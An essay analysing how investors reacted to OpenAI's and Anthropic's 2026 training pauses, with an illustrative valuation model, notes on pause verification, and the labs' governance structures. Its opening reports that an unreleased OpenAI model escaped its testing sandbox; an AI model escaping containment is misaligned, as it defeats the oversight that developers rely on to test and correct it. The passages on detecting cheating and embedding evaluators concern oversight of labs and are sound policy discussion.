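OpenAI disclosed its first pause on 18 August. It had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when it disclosed the pause. Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reports that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which a lab tests a model.

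The company paused training of its latest models again in late September, the Associated Press reported. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

Investors didn't seem alarmed at first. A day after OpenAI shelved the model, Bloomberg reported that the company was discussing a funding round of at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, 64% higher than in March. The talks were at an early stage, but they were driven by investors, who presumably knew about both pauses.

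Some private investors had a reason to welcome the postponed listing, because the longer a company stays private, the more of its growth goes to people who invested early. Greg Martin, co-founder of Rainmaker Securities, which sells stakes in private companies, told Marketplace that he would rather have bought into SpaceX at a valuation of $50 billion than at $1.75 trillion on the stock market.

OpenAI's round then went badly. The company cut its target by a third and the valuation by 11%. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that investors paid in $11 billion on 6 November, with up to $9 billion more to follow. Exame, citing the Financial Times, reports that by 1 December OpenAI had extended the deadline and still hadn't filled the round, although its earlier rounds since ChatGPT's launch had usually beaten their targets.

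The pauses could be part of the explanation, but several other things changed between September and November.

One was what people believed about OpenAI's sales. At the end of September, press reports put its annualised revenue at nearly $70 billion, which made a valuation of $1.4 trillion about 20 times revenue. In early October the Financial Times reported a net figure of $50 billion, and AI shares fell. At 20 times revenue, $50 billion would justify a valuation of only $1 trillion. OpenAI settled on $1.25 trillion, so the lower revenue figure could account for the whole cut and more. (Investors in the round had probably seen OpenAI's own accounts, so the news may have surprised them less than it surprised the public.)

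The wider market fell too. Chip makers' shares lost 14% in the month to 23 October. A private company whose value moved with theirs would have lost slightly more than OpenAI did. Anthropic was also preparing to raise more than $100 billion from investors, many of whom might otherwise have put more into OpenAI.

OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss was also much larger than Anthropic's, at about $13.5 billion, including pay in shares, against $567 million. Exame says this difference has led investors to doubt that the two companies should have such similar valuations. Exame's account of the round also covers the weaker market and Anthropic's listing, but doesn't include the training pauses among the causes.

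Still, a pause can affect investors by reducing sales. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.2 then had a weak start. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have sold better, OpenAI lost revenue because of its caution, and investors who say they care only about revenue were responding to that caution without knowing it. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how well GPT-6.1 Astra would have sold.

### Anthropic's listing and its delayed model

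Anthropic gives better evidence because its shares trade. It first offered them at $70 to $78, then raised the price to $83, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. The main US indexes fell to seven-month lows that day over worries about AI (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

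On the morning the company's shares began trading, its chief executive, Amodei, promised in writing to pace its work, and investors still bought the shares. The first-day rise can't measure how they reacted to the promise, because a first-day rise mostly reflects how low the banks set the offer price.

The shares soon lost the gain. They fell below $83 on 24 November and as low as $73.85 the next day, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). By 27 November they were back at $91.88.

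On Monday 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out Anthropic's steps towards slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January, though no incident had prompted this. Amodei said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and said it would continue if he wasn't satisfied by January.

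Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security, and it has held back the launch of some models while it improves its tools for detecting misuse, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Smaller-scale research continues, which recovers part of the lost time. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

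The shares rose 15.9% that day. An optimist might say that investors reward caution, but there are good reasons to doubt it.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that much of the news was already public, because Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had disclosed a delay of more than a month. Anyone who bought in the offering could have read about it, so the $83 price may already have included the delay's expected cost. That price was above the first range, which doesn't suggest that investors expected the delay to cost much.

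Funds that copy MSCI's global indexes also had to buy Anthropic shares, because MSCI was adding the company to those indexes at the close of trading on 30 November. Such funds do much of their buying near the close, while other traders buy earlier to sell to them. The day's price rise fits this pattern. The shares were up 8% at $99 early on, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026), and 11.4% just after 1 p.m. in New York, according to Профиль's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. More than a quarter of the day's gain came in the last three hours.

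They were already up nearly 4% in Germany at 12:20 p.m. local time, early morning in New York, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026).

Anthropic's shares had also been volatile before Amodei published the essay, climbing 24% from Wednesday's low to Friday's close. An event study needs months of earlier prices to estimate an expected return, and Anthropic had only five daily changes in closing price.

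Besides the delay, Amodei's essay proposed laws that would slow rivals. Investors could dislike the delay but like the prospect of such laws. OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence the same day.

Even so, the rise makes a large penalty unlikely. If the delay had cut the share price by 10%, everything else that day would have had to raise it by about 29%. The rise could easily hide a penalty of 1% or 2%, which would be worth $15 billion to $30 billion for a company of this size.

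The share price kept rising and closed at $121.04 on 3 December, 46% above the offer. finanzen.at's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) puts the company's value at roughly $1.6 trillion at that price, slightly above the $1.5 trillion at the offering. The two totals probably count different numbers of shares, so the price per share is the safer comparison.

This rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because Nasdaq announced on the same Thursday that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq 100 index. The bank JPMorgan expects index funds to buy about $12.7 billion of the shares. Joining the index doesn't guarantee a gain, though. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

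### Did investors punish the pauses?

Investors don't seem to have objected to slowing down in itself. The main evidence that they did is OpenAI, which paused twice and shelved a model in the autumn, and then had to shrink its funding round. But Anthropic also slowed down, and it raised about $107 billion in the same month that OpenAI struggled to find $20 billion.

The two companies slowed down for different reasons, though. OpenAI's August pause followed a security failure, and its researchers had safety concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. An investor who marked OpenAI down might have been reacting to evidence that its models were hard to control, in which case they would have done so even if OpenAI had kept training. Anthropic said nothing had gone wrong, and investors may tolerate a slowdown better when it is a precaution than when it is a response to a problem.

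Investors may also have ignored the pauses because they were too small to matter. Two or six weeks is short compared with the years over which investors expect to earn their money back. Shareholders watching sales would also have had no reason to worry, because Anthropic's products weren't obviously late. It released two new models ten days before the listing, as Tech Trenches notes.

Anthropic delayed Mythos for longer. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. In May, while the public still couldn't use Mythos, investors valued Anthropic at nearly three times what they had the previous November. Anthropic's extremely fast revenue growth explains much of the increase. Withholding a model because it is too good at finding security flaws may also advertise its abilities. A lab that stopped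 before training such a model would have nothing similar to show investors.

Losses and disappointing revenue seem the best explanation for the difference between the two companies. They fit the timing of OpenAI's cut and the reasons the Financial Times' sources gave, and they don't require investors to have treated two slowdowns in opposite ways. However, this explanation rests on a comparison of two companies that differ in almost everything, including how much of their business depends on consumers.

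In 2026 Anthropic announced a delay by itself, and its share price didn't collapse. This is evidence against the strongest version of the view that investors forbid a company from pausing alone. It is only very weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long pause, since they may have been relaxed about a six-week delay because they expected it to end on time.

### What data would decide

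If researchers knew exactly when Amodei posted his essay, they could compare how Anthropic's price and other AI companies' prices moved in the minutes before and after. This would remove most of the effect of index buying at the close.

Suppliers' shares would be another good test. If investors had believed that Anthropic would slow down for long, they should have expected it to buy fewer chips. Shares in Broadcom, one of its main suppliers, should then have fallen relative to other chip makers' on 30 November. For OpenAI, we could check Oracle's shares around 18 August and 28 September, because Oracle relies heavily on OpenAI. Broadcom and Oracle have both traded for years, so there is plenty of data for estimating their expected returns.

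Evidence from OpenAI's private investors could show more clearly than any share price whether the pauses affected investment. Employees and early backers sometimes sell their stakes privately, and the prices of those sales in the weeks around each pause would show whether buyers had changed their minds about the company. Knowing what the investors who turned down the autumn round had asked about would be even more useful. The pauses mattered if those investors asked for OpenAI's release dates and declined after hearing them, but probably didn't if they spent the meetings on its computing bills.

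A better test may come in January, when Anthropic has to decide whether to start training. An extension would be news to investors, and by then the company will have joined the main indexes and its shares will have traded for about two months. The test will still be imperfect, because up to 1.6 billion more shares can come onto the market by early February, and staff who sell then may push the price down whatever Amodei decides.

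## How investors would price a lone pause and a joint one

Share prices from 2026 are little guide to how investors would react to a six-month pause, but a simple calculation can show what their reaction would depend on. Its figures are illustrative, in billions of dollars, and don't describe any real company.

### A worked example

A lab's value has two parts. One is the business it already has, and the other is its chance of leading the industry later, when AI might be far more profitable:

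value = existing business + (chance of leading × value of leading)

Suppose the existing business is worth 400, leading would add 2,000, and investors give the lab a 40% chance of leading. The lab is then worth 400 + 0.4 × 2,000, or 1,200.

Now the lab alone stops training for six months. Its rivals carry on, so investors give it a lower chance of leading, 25%. The prize also arrives six months late, so investors who want a 15% annual return divide its value of 2,000 by the square root of 1.15, about 1.072, which gives 1,865. The lab is now worth 400 + 0.25 × 1,865, or about 866, a fall of 28%.

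If all the leading labs stop for the same six months, the lab's chance stays at 40% and only the delay lowers its value. That value is 400 + 0.4 × 1,865, or about 1,146, a fall of 4.5%. Waiting therefore accounts for only about 54 of the 334 lost in a lone pause, and falling behind accounts for the other 280.

The labs might also use the time to make their models safer. Say the 2,000 already allows for a 10% chance that an accident wipes out the prize, and the joint pause cuts that chance to 5%. The expected prize grows by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.90, and the lab is worth about 1,187, 1% less than if nobody had paused. If the accident would have destroyed the existing business too, the lab is worth about 1,210 with the lower risk, and its shareholders are slightly better off than if nobody had paused.

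A lab that pauses alone can also make its models safer, but the improvement is worth less because the lab is less likely to lead. Even with the same cut in accident risk, the lone pause costs 26%.

### When the order changes

The lone pause comes out worse in this example because it is the only one that lowers the lab's chance of leading. Other assumptions change how much worse:

| What changes | No pause | Lone pause | Joint pause |
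|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,200 | 866 (−28%) | 1,146 (−4.5%) |
| Investors want 30% a year | 1,200 | 839 (−30%) | 1,102 (−8%) |
| The existing business is worth 4,000 | 4,800 | 4,466 (−7%) | 4,746 (−1%) |
| Not leading is still worth 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,566 (−13%) | 1,706 (−5%) |
| Not leading is worth 2,000, the same as leading | 2,400 | 2,265 (−6%) | 2,265 (−6%) |

The third row roughly describes a lab inside a company like Google, where the dollar loss is the same as before but is a small part of the total. The last two rows matter more for the argument about investors. If several labs can do well, a lab loses less by being overtaken, and if leading brings no advantage, a lone pause is no worse than a joint one.

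A short lone pause can leave the lab worth more than a longer joint one. If a six-week lone pause lowers the lab's chance by two percentage points, the lab is worth about 1,148, slightly more than after the six-month joint pause. If its chance stays the same, its value falls only 1%.

The order also reverses if a lab gains by stopping alone, perhaps because customers trust it more afterwards. In the first row, a lone six-month pause recovers its cost if it raises the lab's chance of leading from 40% to 43%. A joint pause would give the lab no such advantage over its rivals.

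A joint pause that leaves out an important rival is worse than the table suggests. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says US labs rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, so a six-month pause could use up half or all of that lead. If the lab's chance of leading fell to 35% as a result, the joint pause would cost 12%.

On the other hand, labs that release nothing new for six months may have less reason to cut prices. If that made the existing business worth 14% more, the joint pause would cost shareholders nothing. This is one reason people are suspicious of labs that ask for one.

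### What markets seem to expect from AI

The example depends heavily on the 2,000, and nobody can observe what investors really think leading is worth. Some economists have looked for clues in interest rates. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have little reason to save. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract their money. In a standard model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly:

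real interest rate = impatience + (a × growth) + yearly chance of extinction

Here *a* measures how much people dislike having more money in some years than in others. If *a* is 1, impatience is 1% and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. Growth of 10% would raise it to 11%, and a 5% yearly chance of extinction would add five percentage points. Chow and his co-authors concluded from the low long-term real rates of the time that markets weren't expecting either such rapid growth or extinction soon. Bond yields have risen since, but heavy borrowing or fear of inflation could also explain the rise.

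Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tested the idea in their 2025 paper *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* by looking at US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, whereas they should have risen if each release had convinced investors that explosive growth was coming. In the paper's model, the fall means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. The sample is small, though, and many things besides AI move bond yields.

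Share prices did respond to at least one AI release. *Generative AI and Firm Values*, by Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, found that after ChatGPT appeared, shares in companies where it could help with workers' tasks outperformed shares in less exposed companies. Investors evidently thought AI would raise some companies' profits, which is a much more modest belief than that it would transform the economy.

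If markets do treat AI as an ordinary profitable technology, investors won't value a lab more highly because a joint pause prevents a catastrophe, and the lab in the example would be worth 1,146 rather than 1,187. Even an investor who fears extinction has no financial reason to pay more for a lab that reduces the risk, because nobody would be left to profit from being right about extinction. None of these studies measured how much investors value a particular lab's position in the AI race, which a lone pause puts at risk.

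### Suppliers and lenders lose either way

A joint pause would cost the labs' shareholders less than a lone one, but it would cost chip makers much more. Suppose four labs each spend 50 a year on chips, half of it for training. If one lab stops buying training chips for six months, the chip makers lose 12.5 out of 200 in sales, about 6%, and they may recover much of that by selling to the other labs, which are short of computing. If all four stop, the chip makers lose 50, or 25%, though long contracts would push some of the loss into later years.

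Lenders to data centres are in a similar position. They earn a fixed return if AI succeeds, so they gain nothing if a lab takes the lead, but they can lose a lot if their tenant stops paying. They could lease the building to a rival after a lone pause, but probably not after a joint one.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a Salesforce event that there was no need to choose between speed and safety or to ask the government to step in, according to the Punto Informatico article *Mark Zuckerberg*. He may well believe this, but Nvidia would be among the biggest losers from a joint pause.

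### Investors who own several rivals

An investor who owns shares in several labs, an arrangement economists call common ownership, also loses less when one lab overtakes another. Suppose two labs are each worth 1,200 and each has a 40% chance of leading. The first pauses alone, loses 15 percentage points of that chance to the second, and falls to 866, while the second rises to 1,500. A fund that owns 1% of each lab loses 1.4%, compared with 28% for someone who owns only the first.

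A joint pause would cost this fund 4.5%, because it delays both labs. The fund should therefore prefer a lone pause, as long as it also owns the lab that benefits. If half of the lost chance goes to a company outside the fund, the lone pause costs it 7.7%, and it should prefer the joint pause.

OpenAI and Anthropic share several backers. Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment firms Coatue, Dragoneer and Fidelity have invested in both. Amazon, another Anthropic shareholder, agreed in February 2026 to put up to $50 billion into OpenAI. Google owns part of Anthropic and competes with it. Since Anthropic entered MSCI's indexes, ordinary savers with a global index fund own shares in Anthropic as well as in Google, Meta and Microsoft.

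Researchers disagree about whether common ownership changes how companies behave. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu studied US airlines, many of which had the same large funds among their biggest shareholders. They compared ticket prices across routes with more and less overlap between the competing airlines' owners, and estimated that common ownership raised prices by 3% to 7%. As a check, they used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, which changed the overlap for reasons unrelated to airfares, and again found higher prices where the overlap grew.

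Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disagreed in their 2022 paper, *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*. The earlier study's measure of overlap also depends on each airline's share of passengers on a route, and they found that these market shares, rather than ownership, produced the link with prices. The result also depended on how much control the earlier researchers assumed shareholders had over bankrupt airlines.

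Even if the original study is right that shared ownership raised airfares by a few percent, a small price increase is a much smaller step than a lab agreeing to be overtaken. Anthropic's founders control most of its shareholder votes, so the funds that also own its rivals couldn't make it stop. Sharing investors with OpenAI hasn't visibly softened Anthropic's competition with it either.

A fund that owns the whole stock market also has to consider how a pause affects its other companies. Suppose those companies are worth 60,000, an AI accident would cut their value by 10%, and a joint pause makes an accident five percentage points less likely. The pause then reduces their expected losses by 300, nearly three times what it costs the two labs together. But if AI would otherwise add 10% to their value, delaying that gain by six months costs about 400. Such a fund could reasonably support or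 oppose a joint pause, depending on which of these numbers it believes.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, described "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

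Dario Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
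3. The US and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Amodei argued that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is the difference between the lone and joint pauses in the example. But training would continue under his plan, and in his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

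The heads of rival labs answered within hours. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Altman also said OpenAI would adopt a similar approach to outside evaluators.

Mark Zuckerberg rejected calls for an industry-wide slowdown. He argued that a lab should slow down when safety requires it, without waiting for an industry-wide agreement. Meta had held back Muse for several months without asking other labs to do the same, "because it was clearly the right thing for people and for us", he wrote, as quoted by Mathur (2026) in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. He also claimed that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall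 behind" (Hindustan Times, *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*). In terms of the example, he expects caution to raise a lab's chance of leading, which is plausible mainly for faults that customers notice. He had also written in August that a policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the US lead, which is hard to reconcile with his pride in a delay of several months.

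Critics suspected a cartel. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) calls the first step credible because Anthropic gives something up, but notes that the other two would also bind its competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules would protect Anthropic from newer companies that couldn't afford to comply. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

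Anthropic slowed down a little on its own by adopting a 14-day waiting period for new models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days for everyone. The ratio between the two waits is a rough guide to how much more caution Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. Even across six generations of models, they would add up to only 12 weeks.

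Shareholders might welcome some of this. In TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, said safety credibility is "the thing public investors are being asked to pay for". But a pause would cost a company much more than publishing an essay.

### Would investors believe in a joint pause?

A lab that secretly breaks a joint pause can gain a lot. If its chance of leading rises to 55% and it doesn't have to wait, the lab in the example is worth 1,500, compared with 1,146 if it complies. A lab that complies while a rival cheats is worth 866, the same as if it had paused alone.

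Investors would have to allow for this from the first day. If they see a 20% chance that some rival will cheat, the complying lab is worth about 1,090, and the joint pause costs it 9% rather than 4.5%. At a 50% chance, it costs 16%. The risk of cheating rises with the number of participants. With three rivals, each 10% likely to cheat, the chance that at least one does is 27%.

An agreement to pause is harder to keep when the winner of the race stands to gain more. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two players choose whether to race or pause. In one outcome, both would like to pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage. In the model, a larger advantage for the winner leaves fewer situations in which any agreement is rational. Investors who pay high prices for labs because they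 expect one to dominate are therefore counting on a large winner's advantage, which also makes a joint pause least likely to last.

Cheating would also be hard to detect. The same article points out that satellites could count missiles for Cold War arms treaties, but a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering users' questions. Amodei's answer is to embed evaluators in the labs. METR, an independent evaluator, began assessing Anthropic in October and has since reported that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, a finding that an auditor under the company's control would be reluctant to publish. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the labs are giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

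Fines would have to be enormous to discourage cheating. Breaking the pause gains the lab 354, so if regulators caught half of all cheats, the fine would need to exceed 708. A better deterrent is to take away what the cheat gained. Amodei's November proposals would let regulators block the training, release or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI. A lab would have little reason to train a model in secret if it could never use it, although regulators would find internal use the hardest to detect.

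*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests how a joint pause could begin. When a lab's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the lab pauses the relevant work. The other labs are told and pause related work too, until the safeguards are adequate. This would remove much of the penalty for admitting to a danger, since the lab that finds it would no longer stop alone. The scheme also gives a lab that is behind a reason to raise alarms, so someone outside the labs would need to confirm the test results.

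A private agreement to pause might be illegal. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the US law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat a promise to slow down together as a restriction on output, which competition law generally forbids whatever the motive. Labs would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and set their own timetables, but that wouldn't commit any of them to pausing. Amodei wants a narrow exemption from competition law, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies.

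Meta is the obvious candidate to stay out of a voluntary pause, and *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its Muse models had reached the frontier by October. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, even though Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's essay. The releases broke no promise, because the essay allowed progress to continue, but they give investors little reason to treat the endorsements as a plan to stop. Investors would probably price a voluntary joint pause much like a lone one until a law covered the companies that stayed out and someone could check that the labs were obeying it.

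## Whether ownership and contract terms can protect a decision to stop

A lab's charter and share structure determine who may legally order a pause, but people with no say in that decision can still make it impractical to carry out. For example, a board can tell its engineers to stop training a model, but it can't make them stay, and the company still owes rent on the machines they were using. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built elaborate protections for the legal right to stop, but they have done much less to ensure that they could afford to.

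### The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI. The non-profit's six directors had a duty to its mission of building AI that benefits humanity, not to investors. Microsoft had committed around $13 billion to OpenAI's commercial arm, but neither it nor any other investor could vote the directors out.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this, and no court overturned the dismissal.

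The staff had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI had been about to let them sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly triple its valuation at the start of the year. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman, and it soon offered jobs at the same pay to anyone who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. The threat was believable because Microsoft already ran OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so the staff could have continued much the same work at Microsoft.

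OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, and the share sale went ahead over the following months.

Microsoft also had some influence through its payments. Semafor reported at the time that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, much of which was to come as computing time rather than cash.

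OpenAI's board did not remove Altman to halt training, and accounts differ on whether safety was a reason at all. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), the directors reportedly acted partly over safety concerns. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, denied that they had removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board and attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had an interest in that conclusion, but Shear had said something similar during the crisis.

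So the crisis mostly shows how hard it is to dismiss a popular chief executive just before a share sale. Delaying one model should be easier, especially if the chief executive agrees. The directors also explained their decision badly, and a board that could show its staff evidence of danger might keep more of them. But a long pause would threaten the value of employees' shares, as Altman's dismissal did, and rivals could again offer them jobs.

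Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think such boards can damage their own cause. They compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever let independent directors overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and the next year Unilever gave the Israeli company the right to sell there permanently. By Gioino's account, Unilever lost $20 billion to $26 billion in market value in the months after the 2021 announcement, though its failed bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business also hurt the shares.

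Fried argues that OpenAI's directors likewise "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed and the people most worried about safety left. He and Reiter know of only three companies, including Anthropic, that have ever given power over investors to people charged with protecting a mission. The pattern is based on the other two, and neither board was trying to pause a technology.

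### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

From 2019, OpenAI limited what its investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Later investors had lower limits, and anything above the limits belonged to the non-profit.

A cap like this changes who loses money when a lab pauses. The imaginary lab from earlier is worth 1,200 because it has an existing business worth 400 and a 40% chance of a further 2,000 for leading the industry. Suppose investors may keep only 600 of the 2,000 and a non-profit gets the other 1,400. The lab then pauses alone for six months, and its chance of leading falls to 25%.

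| Whose stake | No pause | Lone pause | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors, without a cap | 1,200 | 866 | 334 |
| Investors, with a cap | 640 | 540 | 100 |
| The non-profit, with a cap | 560 | 326 | 234 |

The pause costs 334 either way, but under the cap the non-profit bears 70% of it. If the non-profit also controls the board, as OpenAI's did, the people ordering the pause are mostly giving up their own organisation's money. Investors have less reason to object, although they still lose about 16%. A cap of 100 times has little of this effect unless the company becomes enormous.

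OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Investors received ordinary shares. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, began with about 26% of the company's shares, and Microsoft with about 27%. The Foundation also has the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

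The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company. Under terms that OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the Foundation's safety committee can require precautions, including halting a model's release, and on safety questions the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. These terms give a decision to stop good protection against a shareholder who sues or complains. They explicitly cover halting a release, but an order to stop training would probably have to come from the company's full board.

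Ownership and contract terms can't protect a decision to stop if staff walk out or the company runs out of cash, and OpenAI is much more exposed to a cash shortage than Anthropic is. OpenAI's safety committee also isn't very independent of the company, since nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board.

Fried told Gioino that these directors are as free to overrule investors as the 2023 board was, but he describes the present directors as selected by Altman and doubts they will "do anything crazy". He expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general to change the structure if it prevents the company from listing at a reasonable valuation. A pause would make money tight, so a safeguard that OpenAI can renegotiate whenever that happens would do little to protect a decision to pause.

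### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors legal protection if they put safety ahead of profit. But Delaware law lets only shareholders sue over how directors balance profit against other interests, and those shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A member of the public who thinks Anthropic should stop training can't sue its directors for continuing.

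The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, exists partly to fill that gap. It elects four of the company's seven directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the design as lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it didn't expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary commercial decisions. It said they were there for extreme events and could make sure that leaders assessed new models for catastrophic risks instead of putting first place in the market above everything else.

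The trustees can't order a pause. They have no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), and they can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* If they thought a training run was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the four directors they had elected, or replace them with people who agreed. Those four could then outvote the other three directors and tell the executives to stop.

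The trustees would also need to understand the danger. The current four are a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and one seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

The founders also have power through a company owned by all seven of them. It holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of the other three directors. That percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells. A majority of the founders decides how the share votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if the founders can't agree, the share follows the votes of the public shareholders. Outside investors, including any state funds with voting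 shares, can therefore decide these matters only when the founders are split.

Amazon and Google hold mainly Class N shares, which have no vote unless the law requires one. If either company sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares generally become ordinary voting shares.

Put together, these rules protect some pauses much better than others:

| Who orders the pause | Who objects | Can they reverse it by voting? |
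|---|---|---|
| Founders | Public shareholders | No, because they have at most 49.9% |
| Founders | Amazon or Google | No, because most of their shares carry no vote |
| Founders | The trust's four directors | Yes, because they are a majority of the board |
| The trust's directors | Public shareholders | No, unless every founder joins them |
| The trust's directors | All seven founders and most of the staff | Probably, by dissolving the trust |

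The last row looks most like OpenAI in 2023. According to NPR, dissolving the trust requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of the shareholders entitled to vote. Other employees hold a special class of share that votes only on a few issues, probably including this one. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warns that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for a couple of months, founders and employees could "ally against the trustee". Mowshowitz also thinks the two groups together can overrule the trust. Any one founder could block that by siding with the trustees.

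This is a big change from the rules before the listing, when a large enough majority of investors could end the trust. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written under those rules, a critic complained that Anthropic had never shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried saw the same rule as a strength, because trustees who knew investors could remove them would avoid extreme decisions. Anthropic has now moved most of that power from outside investors to its own people. That makes it easier for Amodei to keep his listing-day promise to pace the company's work, but it helps less if the trustees want to stop and he doesn't.

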